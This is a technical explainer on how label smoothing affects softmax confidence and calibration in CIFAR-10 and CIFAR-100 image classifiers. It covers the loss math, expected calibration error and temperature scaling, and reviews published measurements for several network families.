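# Label smoothing, softmax confidence and calibration in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers

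## Softmax scores, calibration and the two image datasets

Label smoothing is a technique for training neural network classifiers. Ordinary training assigns a target probability of 1 to the correct class for each example and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability from the correct class, often 5% or 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. The technique began in 2015 as a way to make image classifiers a little more accurate. It also changes the scores a classifier gives its answers, and most later research on it concerns that effect.

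The scores matter because people base decisions on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a human doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. If the network gives a score of 95% to diagnoses that are right only 70% of the time, the doctor sees too few of the doubtful cases.

### From logits to a loss

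The last layer of an image classifier produces one raw number for each class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into positive scores that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k and p_k is its score. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and that score is its confidence.

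Suppose a network with three classes (cat, dog and truck) produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts "cat" with 84.4% confidence. The scores depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same scores. Because the cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit, the cat score is e² (about 7.4) times the dog score, whatever the truck logit is.

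Training compares these scores with a target. The usual target is a one-hot label, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class; for a photograph of a cat it is (1, 0, 0). The standard measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy, where q_k is the target for class k:

H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

With a one-hot label, every term but one is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's score. Statisticians call this the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat, 2.17 if it shows a dog and 3.17 if it shows a truck. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training images.

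Expected NLL is lowest when the scores equal the true class probabilities, a standard result that Guo and colleagues note. Minimizing it therefore does not, in principle, require inflated scores. Networks trained on a finite set of one-hot labels still tend to end up overconfident.

### Calibration and how researchers measure it

A confidence of 84.4% is useful as a probability only if about 84.4% of the predictions at that level are right. A classifier is calibrated when this holds at every level:

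P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for all p between 0 and 1

Out of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out that the same network can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. He considers overconfidence worse because it creates a false sense of security.

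Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, so one outcome can't confirm or refute a confidence of 84.4%. Good calibration alone doesn't make scores useful. Valdenegro-Toro describes a degenerate case in which a classifier gives every image the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A training method can improve calibration while making scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

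Researchers can't check the formal condition exactly, because confidence is continuous and almost no two predictions share the same value. They therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few images.

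The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and takes the bin sizes into account:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In this formula, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Here is the calculation for 100 invented predictions in three bins of equal width.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of total × gap |
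|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 55% | 50% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 9.0 |

The ECE is 1.0 + 1.5 + 9.0 = 11.5 percentage points, which many papers would write as 0.115. Most of it comes from the top bin, which has the widest gap and the most predictions. The difference between mean confidence (76.5%) and overall accuracy (67%) is smaller, at 9.5 points, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE prevents this offsetting between bins by taking the absolute gap in each one, but errors within a bin can still cancel.

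Guo and colleagues took ECE from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), who used it for two-class classifiers in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Guo and colleagues computed it with 15 bins of equal width, each about 6.7 percentage points wide. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, still use 15 equal-width bins. They describe ECE as the most widely used calibration metric but warn that its value depends on the binning. With ten classes, the lowest of the 15 bins is always empty, because the highest of ten scores that sum to one can't be below 10%.

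### Temperature scaling

Researchers can also correct the scores after training, without touching the network's weights. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Guo and colleagues introduced it for this purpose as a simplification of Platt scaling, an older method that John Platt devised for support vector machines. The logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give these scores at three temperatures:

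| Class | Logit | Score at T = 0.5 | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Raising T to 2 lowers the confidence from 84.4% to 62.9%, but the prediction remains "cat". Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so accuracy is the same at any temperature. As T grows, all K scores approach 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1.

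The standard way to choose T is to minimize the NLL on held-out images, which were not used to fit the weights. In the example, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.46 when the photograph shows a cat, and lowers it from 2.17 to 1.46 when it shows a dog. If more than about 29% of photographs with these logits showed dogs and the rest showed cats, T = 2 would give the lower average loss. An overconfident network makes more mistakes than its scores imply, so minimizing the loss gives a temperature above 1, while for an underconfident network it gives one below 1.

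The search is for a single number, T, and Guo and colleagues report that it takes a fraction of a second. Because the same T applies to every image, temperature scaling can remove overconfidence shared across predictions, but it can't raise confidence on some images while lowering it on others.

### The smoothed label

Label smoothing acts earlier, on the training target. It replaces the one-hot label q with a mixture of q and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

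q'_k = (1 − α) q_k + α/K

α is the smoothing strength, which some papers write as ε. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the true class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the nine others gets 0.01. With a hundred classes, the targets are 0.901 and 0.001. Because α is spread evenly over all classes, including the true one, the wrong classes together receive slightly less than α, 0.09 with ten classes and 0.099 with a hundred.

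The formula comes from Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper on the design of the Inception network. They interpret the smoothed target as the distribution of the label that results when the true label is replaced, with probability α, by one drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one.

"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" proposed label smoothing to make the network less confident and so reduce overfitting, because a network that learns to put all its probability on the training labels may do worse on new images. The paper evaluated the method by its error rate on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. With α = 0.1, smoothing reduced the share of images whose top-scoring class was wrong from 23.1% to 22.8%, and the share whose true class was missing from the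 top five from 6.3% to 6.1%. These gains are small, and the next change to the same network, a redesign of one of its layers, reduced the first figure to 21.6%.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) used reliability diagrams and expected calibration error (ECE) to test whether label smoothing brings confidence into line with accuracy. CIFAR-100 was one of their test cases.

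### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created the two CIFAR datasets from a larger collection named 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Krizhevsky's web page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 |
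| Test images per class | 1,000 | 100 |
| Superclasses | none | 20, with 5 classes each |

The CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They don't overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks.

CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses. Nine cover animals, such as aquatic mammals, reptiles and insects, and one covers people (baby, boy, girl, man, woman). Three cover trees, flowers, and fruit and vegetables, three cover household objects, two cover outdoor scenes and structures, and two cover vehicles. Classes within a superclass can look very alike, such as the maple, oak, palm, pine and willow classes in the tree superclass. Label smoothing does not use this grouping, so the smoothed target for a picture of a maple gives "oak" the same probability as "rocket".

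Calibration research relies on these datasets partly because training on them takes little compute. A fair comparison of training methods requires many networks, with several smoothing strengths and several random starts for each. *ResNet* (2025) uses CIFAR-10 because it is complex enough to show the benefit of deeper networks but still practical for repeated experiments. Using these datasets also keeps new work consistent with earlier studies. Guo and colleagues split the CIFAR images into 45,000 for training, 5,000 held out for choosing T, and 10,000 for testing. Horowitz and Gal (2026) use the same proportions and try smoothing strengths of 0.05 and 0.1.

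Three families of networks recur in these experiments.

- ResNet, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, has shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The number in a name such as ResNet-56 is the count of layers.
- Wide-ResNet, from Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, uses fewer but wider layers. WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each ten times as wide as in the original design.
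- DenseNet, from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, feeds each layer the outputs of all the layers before it.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured a test error of 4.17% for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 20.50% on CIFAR-100, or roughly 420 and 2,050 wrong answers among 10,000 test images. If the CIFAR-10 network were calibrated, its mean confidence would be nearly 96%, and at least three quarters of its predictions would fall in the top three of the 15 bins. The lower bins would then hold few images each, so their accuracies would be rough estimates. A calibrated network on CIFAR-100 would have a mean confidence of about 80%, and many more of its predictions could have middling confidence.

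## Why training on one-hot labels makes classifiers overconfident

Wide-ResNets trained on one-hot labels are overconfident. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.52 percentage points for a 32-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 15.00 points on CIFAR-100. Other convolutional networks of that period were overconfident too. The loss function explains much of this, because training can keep lowering the loss after the network classifies every training image correctly.

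### No finite logits bring the loss to zero

For an image whose true class is y, the softmax formula turns the one-hot loss into an expression that contains only gaps between logits:

−log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j)))

Every term in the sum is positive for any logits, so the loss is always above zero. It approaches zero only as the gap between the true logit and each of the others grows without limit. The prediction is already correct once the true logit is the largest.

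Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong logits are equal. A gap of 6.8 between the true logit and the others gives the true class a softmax probability p_y of 99%, a gap of 9.1 gives 99.9%, and a gap of 11.4 gives 99.99%. The loss at these three points is about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Each step lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the slope of the loss with respect to the true logit, p_y − 1, shrinks too. But the slope never reaches zero, so there is always a small push towards a wider gap.

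Enlarging the weights of the last layer is a simple way to widen every gap at once. Doubling them (and any constants the layer adds) doubles all the logits, which has the same effect on the scores as a temperature of 0.5. The result for the earlier example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, is as follows.

| Logits multiplied by | Score for "cat" | Loss if the image shows a cat | Loss if it shows a dog |
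|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.170 | 2.170 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 0.021 | 4.021 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 6.003 |

If every training image with these logits shows a cat, enlarging the logits lowers the training loss each time. Suppose, however, that 80% of new images with the same logits show cats and 20% show dogs. Their average loss rises from 0.57 to 0.82 and then to 1.20. Accuracy stays at 80%, while confidence rises from 84.4% to 99.7%.

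Training with cross-entropy can make a network overconfident even though the expected loss is lowest at the true probabilities. If the training set contained cat-like dogs in their true proportion, and the network could not tell them from cats, the loss on those dogs would rise as the logits grew, and this would stop the growth. But a large network can fit nearly every label in a finite training set, so late in training there are few mistakes left to limit the logits.

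Gradient descent can keep increasing a network's weights and logit gaps after the training error has reached zero, provided the network can separate the training classes perfectly and its outputs scale up with its weights. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a paper on the side effects of more efficient training, draws on results by Soudry and colleagues (2018) and by Lyu and Li (2020) for this point, and adds that the growth "does not by itself imply poorer calibration". Rising confidence harms calibration only where accuracy fails to rise with it.

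A network that classifies every training image correctly is not overconfident when it gives those images scores near 100%. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) bounds the ECE on the training set using the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Let Q be the average of exp(−margin) over the training images. Once the network classifies all of them correctly, the training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where K is the number of classes. As the margins grow, Q shrinks towards zero, and so does the training ECE.

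The bound gives no such assurance for test images. A misclassified image has a negative margin by definition, and test images are not in the training loss, so nothing in the loss directly raises that margin. The network can become more confident in its wrong answer as its weights grow. In an extreme case, Morosini and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, a recent optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) had already shown that test ECE is at most the training ECE plus the difference between the two. When the training ECE is small, nearly all the miscalibration on new images must come from that difference.

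### Test loss can rise while test error falls

Guo and colleagues recorded the effect while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a technique that skips randomly chosen layers during training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, by a factor of ten. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Over the rest of the run, the loss rose while the error fell from 29% to 27%. The temperature that best corrected the scores rose throughout training, as one would expect if the logits were growing too large.

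Error and loss can move in opposite directions because error only counts wrong answers, while the loss also depends on how wrong the scores are. An image whose true class gets a score of 0.01% adds 9.2 to the total loss, about as much as 900 images whose true class gets 99%. A network can correct a few hundred mistakes and still have a higher average loss if its confidence scores rise on the images it still gets wrong.

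Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues tested this explanation in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 150, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. After the first drop in learning rate, test loss and test expected calibration error (ECE) both rose. They then averaged the test loss separately over correctly classified and misclassified images. The loss kept falling on the correctly classified images, and the entire increase in test loss came from the misclassified ones.

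Entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the classes, fell for both correctly classified and misclassified test images, so the scores were becoming more peaked whether or not the peak was on the right class. As accuracy improves during training, the easier images leave the misclassified group, and this alone could raise the average loss of those that remain. But the average loss over all test images rose too, which images changing groups cannot explain.

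In the same run, minimizing the loss kept raising the network's confidence on some images it already classified correctly. By epoch 300, the ResNet-50 made no errors on the training set, so further training could improve only the loss. Mukhoti and colleagues sorted the training images into 25 confidence bins and found that some were still moving up into the top bin between epochs 300 and 350.

The last layer's weights were at first smaller in the network trained with cross-entropy than in networks trained with focal loss, which reduces the contribution of images that already have a high score. Between epochs 150 and 250, the cross-entropy network's weights became the larger ones, and the network became miscalibrated over the same period. This timing fits the explanation that growing weights cause miscalibration, though it doesn't prove that they are the whole cause.

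To isolate the effect, Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a model with just two weights on artificial two-class data. Cross-entropy and focal loss led to the same boundary between the classes, but cross-entropy gave much larger weights, and the cross-entropy model made nearly all of its mistakes with confidence above 90%. The larger weights are more convincing evidence than the confident mistakes, because the researchers had flipped a tenth of the labels, so even a calibrated model would have made many of its mistakes at around 90% confidence.

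At the end of the full CIFAR-10 run, the ResNet-50 gave more than 99% confidence to 95.9% of the test images, and it classified 96.7% of those correctly. It got about 315 of them wrong, which was nearly two thirds of all its mistakes. A calibrated network would have got fewer than 100 wrong at that confidence. In one case, the ResNet-50 labelled an automobile a truck with 99.99% confidence.

### Why stopping early is a poor cure

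If calibration deteriorates after epoch 150, stopping training there might prevent it. Mukhoti and colleagues tested early stopping with the same ResNet-50, choosing the stopping point by three different measures on held-out validation images.

| Stopping rule | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69 |
| Lowest validation loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28 |
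| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46 |
| No early stopping | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35 |

Stopping at epoch 151 cut the ECE by more than half, but the model misclassified about 240 more of the 10,000 test images because the later epochs improved accuracy as well as inflating the confidence scores. Stopping at the lowest validation loss gave clearly lower accuracy than the full run, and the model was still not very well calibrated.

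Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Early Stopping* why this rule can only give a compromise. Cross-entropy splits exactly into two parts. The calibration error is how much the best possible correction of the scores would lower the loss. The refinement error is the loss that would remain after that correction, and it reflects how well the scores distinguish the classes. When the researchers estimated both errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two were lowest at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total minimized neither. They recommend choosing the epoch by refinement error alone and correcting the calibration after training.

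### Which networks are most overconfident

In the best-known comparison in this literature, Guo and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100: a five-layer version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was far more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The full results, before any correction of the scores, cover five networks.

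| Network | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE (points) | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02 | 44.92% | 4.85 |
| DenseNet-40 | 5.91% | 3.28 | 26.45% | 10.37 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 5.64% | 4.12 | 24.91% | 12.67 |
| Wide-ResNet-32 | 6.96% | 4.52 | 28.00% | 15.00 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60 | 27.83% | 16.53 |

The low ECE on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects how few mistakes there are. A network that gave every image 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and overconfidence can't raise ECE above that. A network with 6.21% error therefore has little room to be overconfident. ResNet-110's ECE was 74% of its error rate on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100, while LeNet's was 19% and 11%. Relative to error rate, the gap between the older LeNet and the newer ResNet-110 is large on both datasets.

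LeNet and ResNet-110 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what causes the difference in calibration. Guo and colleagues therefore varied four features, one at a time.

- **Depth and width.** They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, first with more and more layers of 64 filters each, then with 14 layers and more and more filters per layer. ECE grew substantially in both series, even as error tended to fall. The smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated.
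- **Batch normalisation.** This technique keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range and makes training easier. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network improved accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, at both high and low learning rates.
- **Weight decay.** This shrinks the weights a little at every step. In a 110-layer ResNet, more weight decay meant better calibration, and the improvement continued well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

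Depth, width and weight decay all fit the argument about logits. A bigger network can fit the whole training set, after which further training can only increase its confidence, and weight decay penalises large weights. Batch normalisation fits less neatly, and Guo and colleagues say it is difficult to pinpoint how it affects the final predictions. They also state that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these factors. That seems right, because changing a network's depth changes its training speed and generalisation as well as its capacity. Even a series of experiments that varies a single setting therefore doesn't isolate one mechanism.

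The name of an architecture is a poor guide to its calibration. DenseNet-40 had the lowest ECE of the four deep networks in the 2017 results, but in the 2020 experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the larger DenseNet-121 had the highest ECE of the four networks tested, at 20.98 points on CIFAR-100 with 24.52% error. A 26-layer Wide-ResNet had the lowest, at 15.33 points.

How overconfident a network trained on one-hot labels becomes also depends on the optimiser. Morosini and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with one-hot labels and four optimisers, in short runs of 10,000 steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave an ECE of 8.1 points, Muon 6.5 and AdamW 6.1. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, gave 2.0. It also produced the most accurate network, at 85.0% against 75.2% for stochastic gradient descent, but even as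 a share of the error rate, its ECE was less than half that of stochastic gradient descent.

### Whether newer networks are still overconfident

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and related datasets. Several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated, which qualifies the claim that modern networks are overconfident. The best included the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. For one family of ResNets, longer pretraining raised accuracy and worsened calibration, as expected from the logit argument, while the size of the pretraining dataset had no consistent effect. The team suspected that architecture was a major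 factor, but the models also differed in training method and data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three more recent image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older vision transformer. These models combine new architectures with heavy pretraining and strong regularisation (methods that limit overfitting), so the results don't isolate the effect of one-hot labels. They do show that large, accurate networks aren't always overconfident.

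Unlike CIFAR training, pretraining on a very large dataset may involve only one pass through the data. Each image is then new to the network, so a confident mistake on it raises the training loss just as it would raise the test loss. Berta and colleagues note that models trained this way are often well calibrated, but tend to lose this calibration during fine-tuning, when they pass repeatedly through a smaller dataset.

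*Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent broad set of CIFAR measurements. It covers two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, and three convolutional networks. Its uncorrected ECE values appear here next to those from 2020, all in percentage points and with 15 bins.

| Network | CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Chakraborty and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Chakraborty and colleagues |
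|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 1.93 | – | 7.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.71 | 17.52 | 8.62 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.52 | 1.44 | 20.98 | 7.60 |
| ViT-S | – | 1.80 | – | 7.98 |
| ViT-B | – | 1.97 | – | 10.79 |

Of the transformers, ViT-S was calibrated about as well as the convolutional networks, and ViT-B had the highest ECE on both datasets. This counts against the idea that replacing convolutions is enough to make a network calibrated, though it doesn't contradict the ImageNet results.

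The 2026 values for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are less than half the 2020 values. The architectures and datasets are the same, so the difference must come from how the two groups trained their networks. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports 4.34 and 17.53 points for ResNet-50, almost exactly the 2020 values, but its networks started from the weights that Mukhoti and colleagues had trained, so the agreement does not independently confirm that one-hot training typically leads to an ECE of 17 points on CIFAR-100. A value of 8 points may be as typical.

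ECE rises further when test images are corrupted or training data is imbalanced. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested ViT-B on CIFAR-100 images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, its ECE rose from 10.79 points to 15.66 at the mildest level and 32.96 at the most severe. Imbalanced training data, in which some classes have far fewer images than others, had a stronger effect. ResNet-50's ECE rose from 8.62 points on the standard CIFAR-100 to 19.53 on a mildly imbalanced version and 48.64 on an extremely imbalanced one.

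## How a smoothed label changes the loss, the gradient and the best attainable score

With a one-hot label, the loss on a training image keeps falling as the true class's logit rises further above the others. Label smoothing puts the minimum loss at a finite gap between them, so confidence beyond that point raises the loss even when the prediction is right.

### The optimum on a training image

Cross-entropy is the sum of a part that depends only on the target and a part that measures how far the scores are from it:

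H(q', p) = H(q') + KL(q' ‖ p)

H(q') is the entropy of the smoothed target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k q'_k log(q'_k / p_k), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training can't change H(q'), so the loss is lowest when the scores equal the target. The true class then has a score of 1 − α + α/K, and every other class has α/K.

The ratio of two softmax scores is e raised to the difference between their logits. The best gap between the true logit and each of the others is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their targets:

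gap = ln((K(1 − α) + α) / α)

*Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) derives the same value in the form ln(K/α + 1 − K). The gap grows without limit as α approaches zero and the labels become one-hot.

| Classes | α | Best score, true class | Best score, each other class | Logit gap | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 5.25 | 0.282 |
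| 10 | 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.010 | 4.51 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.9505 | 0.0005 | 7.55 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 6.80 | 0.778 |

The number of classes barely affects the best score but strongly affects the gap, because 99 small exponentials add up to more than nine of them do. A gap of 6.8 gives 99% confidence with ten classes but only 90.1% with a hundred. The entropy of the target, shown in the last column, is well above zero, so a training loss of 0.5 can be a perfect fit, and comparing it with the loss of a network trained on one-hot labels is meaningless.

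Trained networks do end up near the predicted gap. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) trains a modified ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without smoothing, then measures the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest on validation images. For 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the theoretical gap is about 9.1. The smoothed network's gaps centred on that value, with fewer extremes than the other network's, so the limit on the logits also applies to images outside the training set.

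### Two conventions for α

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* differs slightly from the original 2015 paper in spreading α over only the K − 1 wrong classes, so the true class gets 1 − α and each wrong class gets α/(K − 1). Mukhoti and colleagues do the same in their focal loss paper. The gap becomes ln((K − 1)(1 − α)/α). With ten classes and α = 0.1, the best score is 0.900 instead of 0.910 and the gap is 4.39 instead of 4.51. With a hundred classes, the differences almost disappear (0.900 against 0.901, and 6.79 against 6.80).

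Multiplying an α from the original convention by (K − 1)/K converts it to the K − 1 version, so an original α of 0.1 becomes 0.09 with ten classes. Both versions remain in use. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) calls the K − 1 version standard, while *probly* (2026), which benchmarks methods for estimating uncertainty, uses α/K with α = 0.1. At the usual smoothing strengths, the two versions differ by at most about one percentage point of confidence, so the difference can't explain large disagreements between CIFAR studies.

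### The gradient changes sign at the target

Because the targets sum to one, the loss simplifies to

H(q', p) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k q'_k z_k

and its slope with respect to any logit is

∂H/∂z_k = p_k − q'_k

The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the score minus the target, for both one-hot and smoothed labels. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises a logit whose score is below its target and lowers one whose score is above. Under a one-hot label, the true class has a target of 1, which its score can never exceed, so gradient descent always raises its logit. If smoothing reduces that target to 0.91, the score can exceed it, and gradient descent then lowers the logit.

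The following values are for ten classes and α = 0.1, with equal logits for the nine wrong classes. The slopes are with respect to the true class's logit.

| Logit gap | True-class score | One-hot loss | One-hot slope | Smoothed loss | Smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.891 | −0.410 |
| 4.5 | 91% | 0.094 | −0.090 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 6.8 | 99% | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.621 | +0.080 |
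| 9.1 | 99.9% | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.820 | +0.089 |
| 11.4 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 1.027 | +0.090 |

The slope can be much steeper below the optimum than above it. It is close to −0.91 when the true class has a score near zero, but on the overconfident side it never exceeds α(1 − 1/K), which is 0.09 here. Smoothing therefore counters overconfidence only gently, but it keeps doing so as confidence rises. At 99.99% the slope is still close to 0.09, while the one-hot slope is almost zero. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* relies on this property to keep gradients from vanishing in the earlier layers as a network becomes overconfident late in training. The gradient does still vanish at the smoothed optimum.

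Label smoothing gives every wrong class a small positive target. Suppose that, given a picture of a cat, a CIFAR-10 network assigns probabilities of 0.03 to "dog" and 0.0001 to "truck". A one-hot label pushes both logits down. Smoothing with α = 0.1 sets both targets to 0.01, which pushes the "dog" logit down and the "truck" logit up. Müller and colleagues write that smoothing encourages the gap between the correct logit and the incorrect ones to be a constant that depends on α.

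A network uses the same weights for all its training images, so it generally can't reach the exact optimum for each one. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, work out this compromise for linear classifiers. Any convex penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing, stops the weights from growing without limit and makes training cluster the logits as tightly as possible around a finite target. In their simulations, the size of the weights varied strongly with α, but the direction of the weights, which determines accuracy, hardly changed once α was above zero.

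They also trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 features from a frozen ResNet-18, using a squared penalty on the logits instead of label smoothing. Accuracy jumped when they added the penalty, then stayed about level as they strengthened it. A network that learns its own features may behave differently, but the result is consistent with α mainly affecting how confident the classifier is, and having much less effect on which answers it gets right.

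### Smoothing as an added penalty

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so a mixture of two targets gives the same mixture of two losses. With u for the uniform distribution, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* writes

H(q', p) = (1 − α) H(q, p) + α H(u, p)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The uniform term, H(u, p), is the average of −log p_k over all classes, and it is lowest when every class has a score of 1/K. It grows without limit as any score approaches zero, and the wrong classes' scores do approach zero when a network becomes very confident. At 99% confidence in the ten-class case, the ordinary loss is 0.010 and the uniform term is 6.12. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, they add up to the 0.621 in the table, nearly all of it from the uniform term.

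Subtracting the ordinary loss from the uniform term removes the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, which appears in both. Only logits remain:

H(q', p) = H(q, p) + α (z_y − z̄)

Here z_y is the true class's logit and z̄ is the mean of all K logits. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to analyse how smoothing affects individual predictions. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and truck are 3, 1 and 0, so their mean is 1.33. If the photograph shows a cat, smoothing with α = 0.1 adds 0.1 × 1.67 to the loss, which rises from 0.170 to 0.337. If it shows a dog, the true logit is below the mean, so the loss falls slightly, from 2.170 to 2.137.

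This version shows why the optimum is finite. The penalty pushes the true class's logit down with a constant force of α(1 − 1/K). The ordinary loss pushes it up with a force of 1 − p_y, which shrinks as the true class's score p_y rises. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the two forces balance when 1 − p_y = 0.09, or p_y = 0.91. The penalty pushes the true class's logit down even when another class has the highest score, which affects how the smoothed model's scores rank right and wrong predictions.

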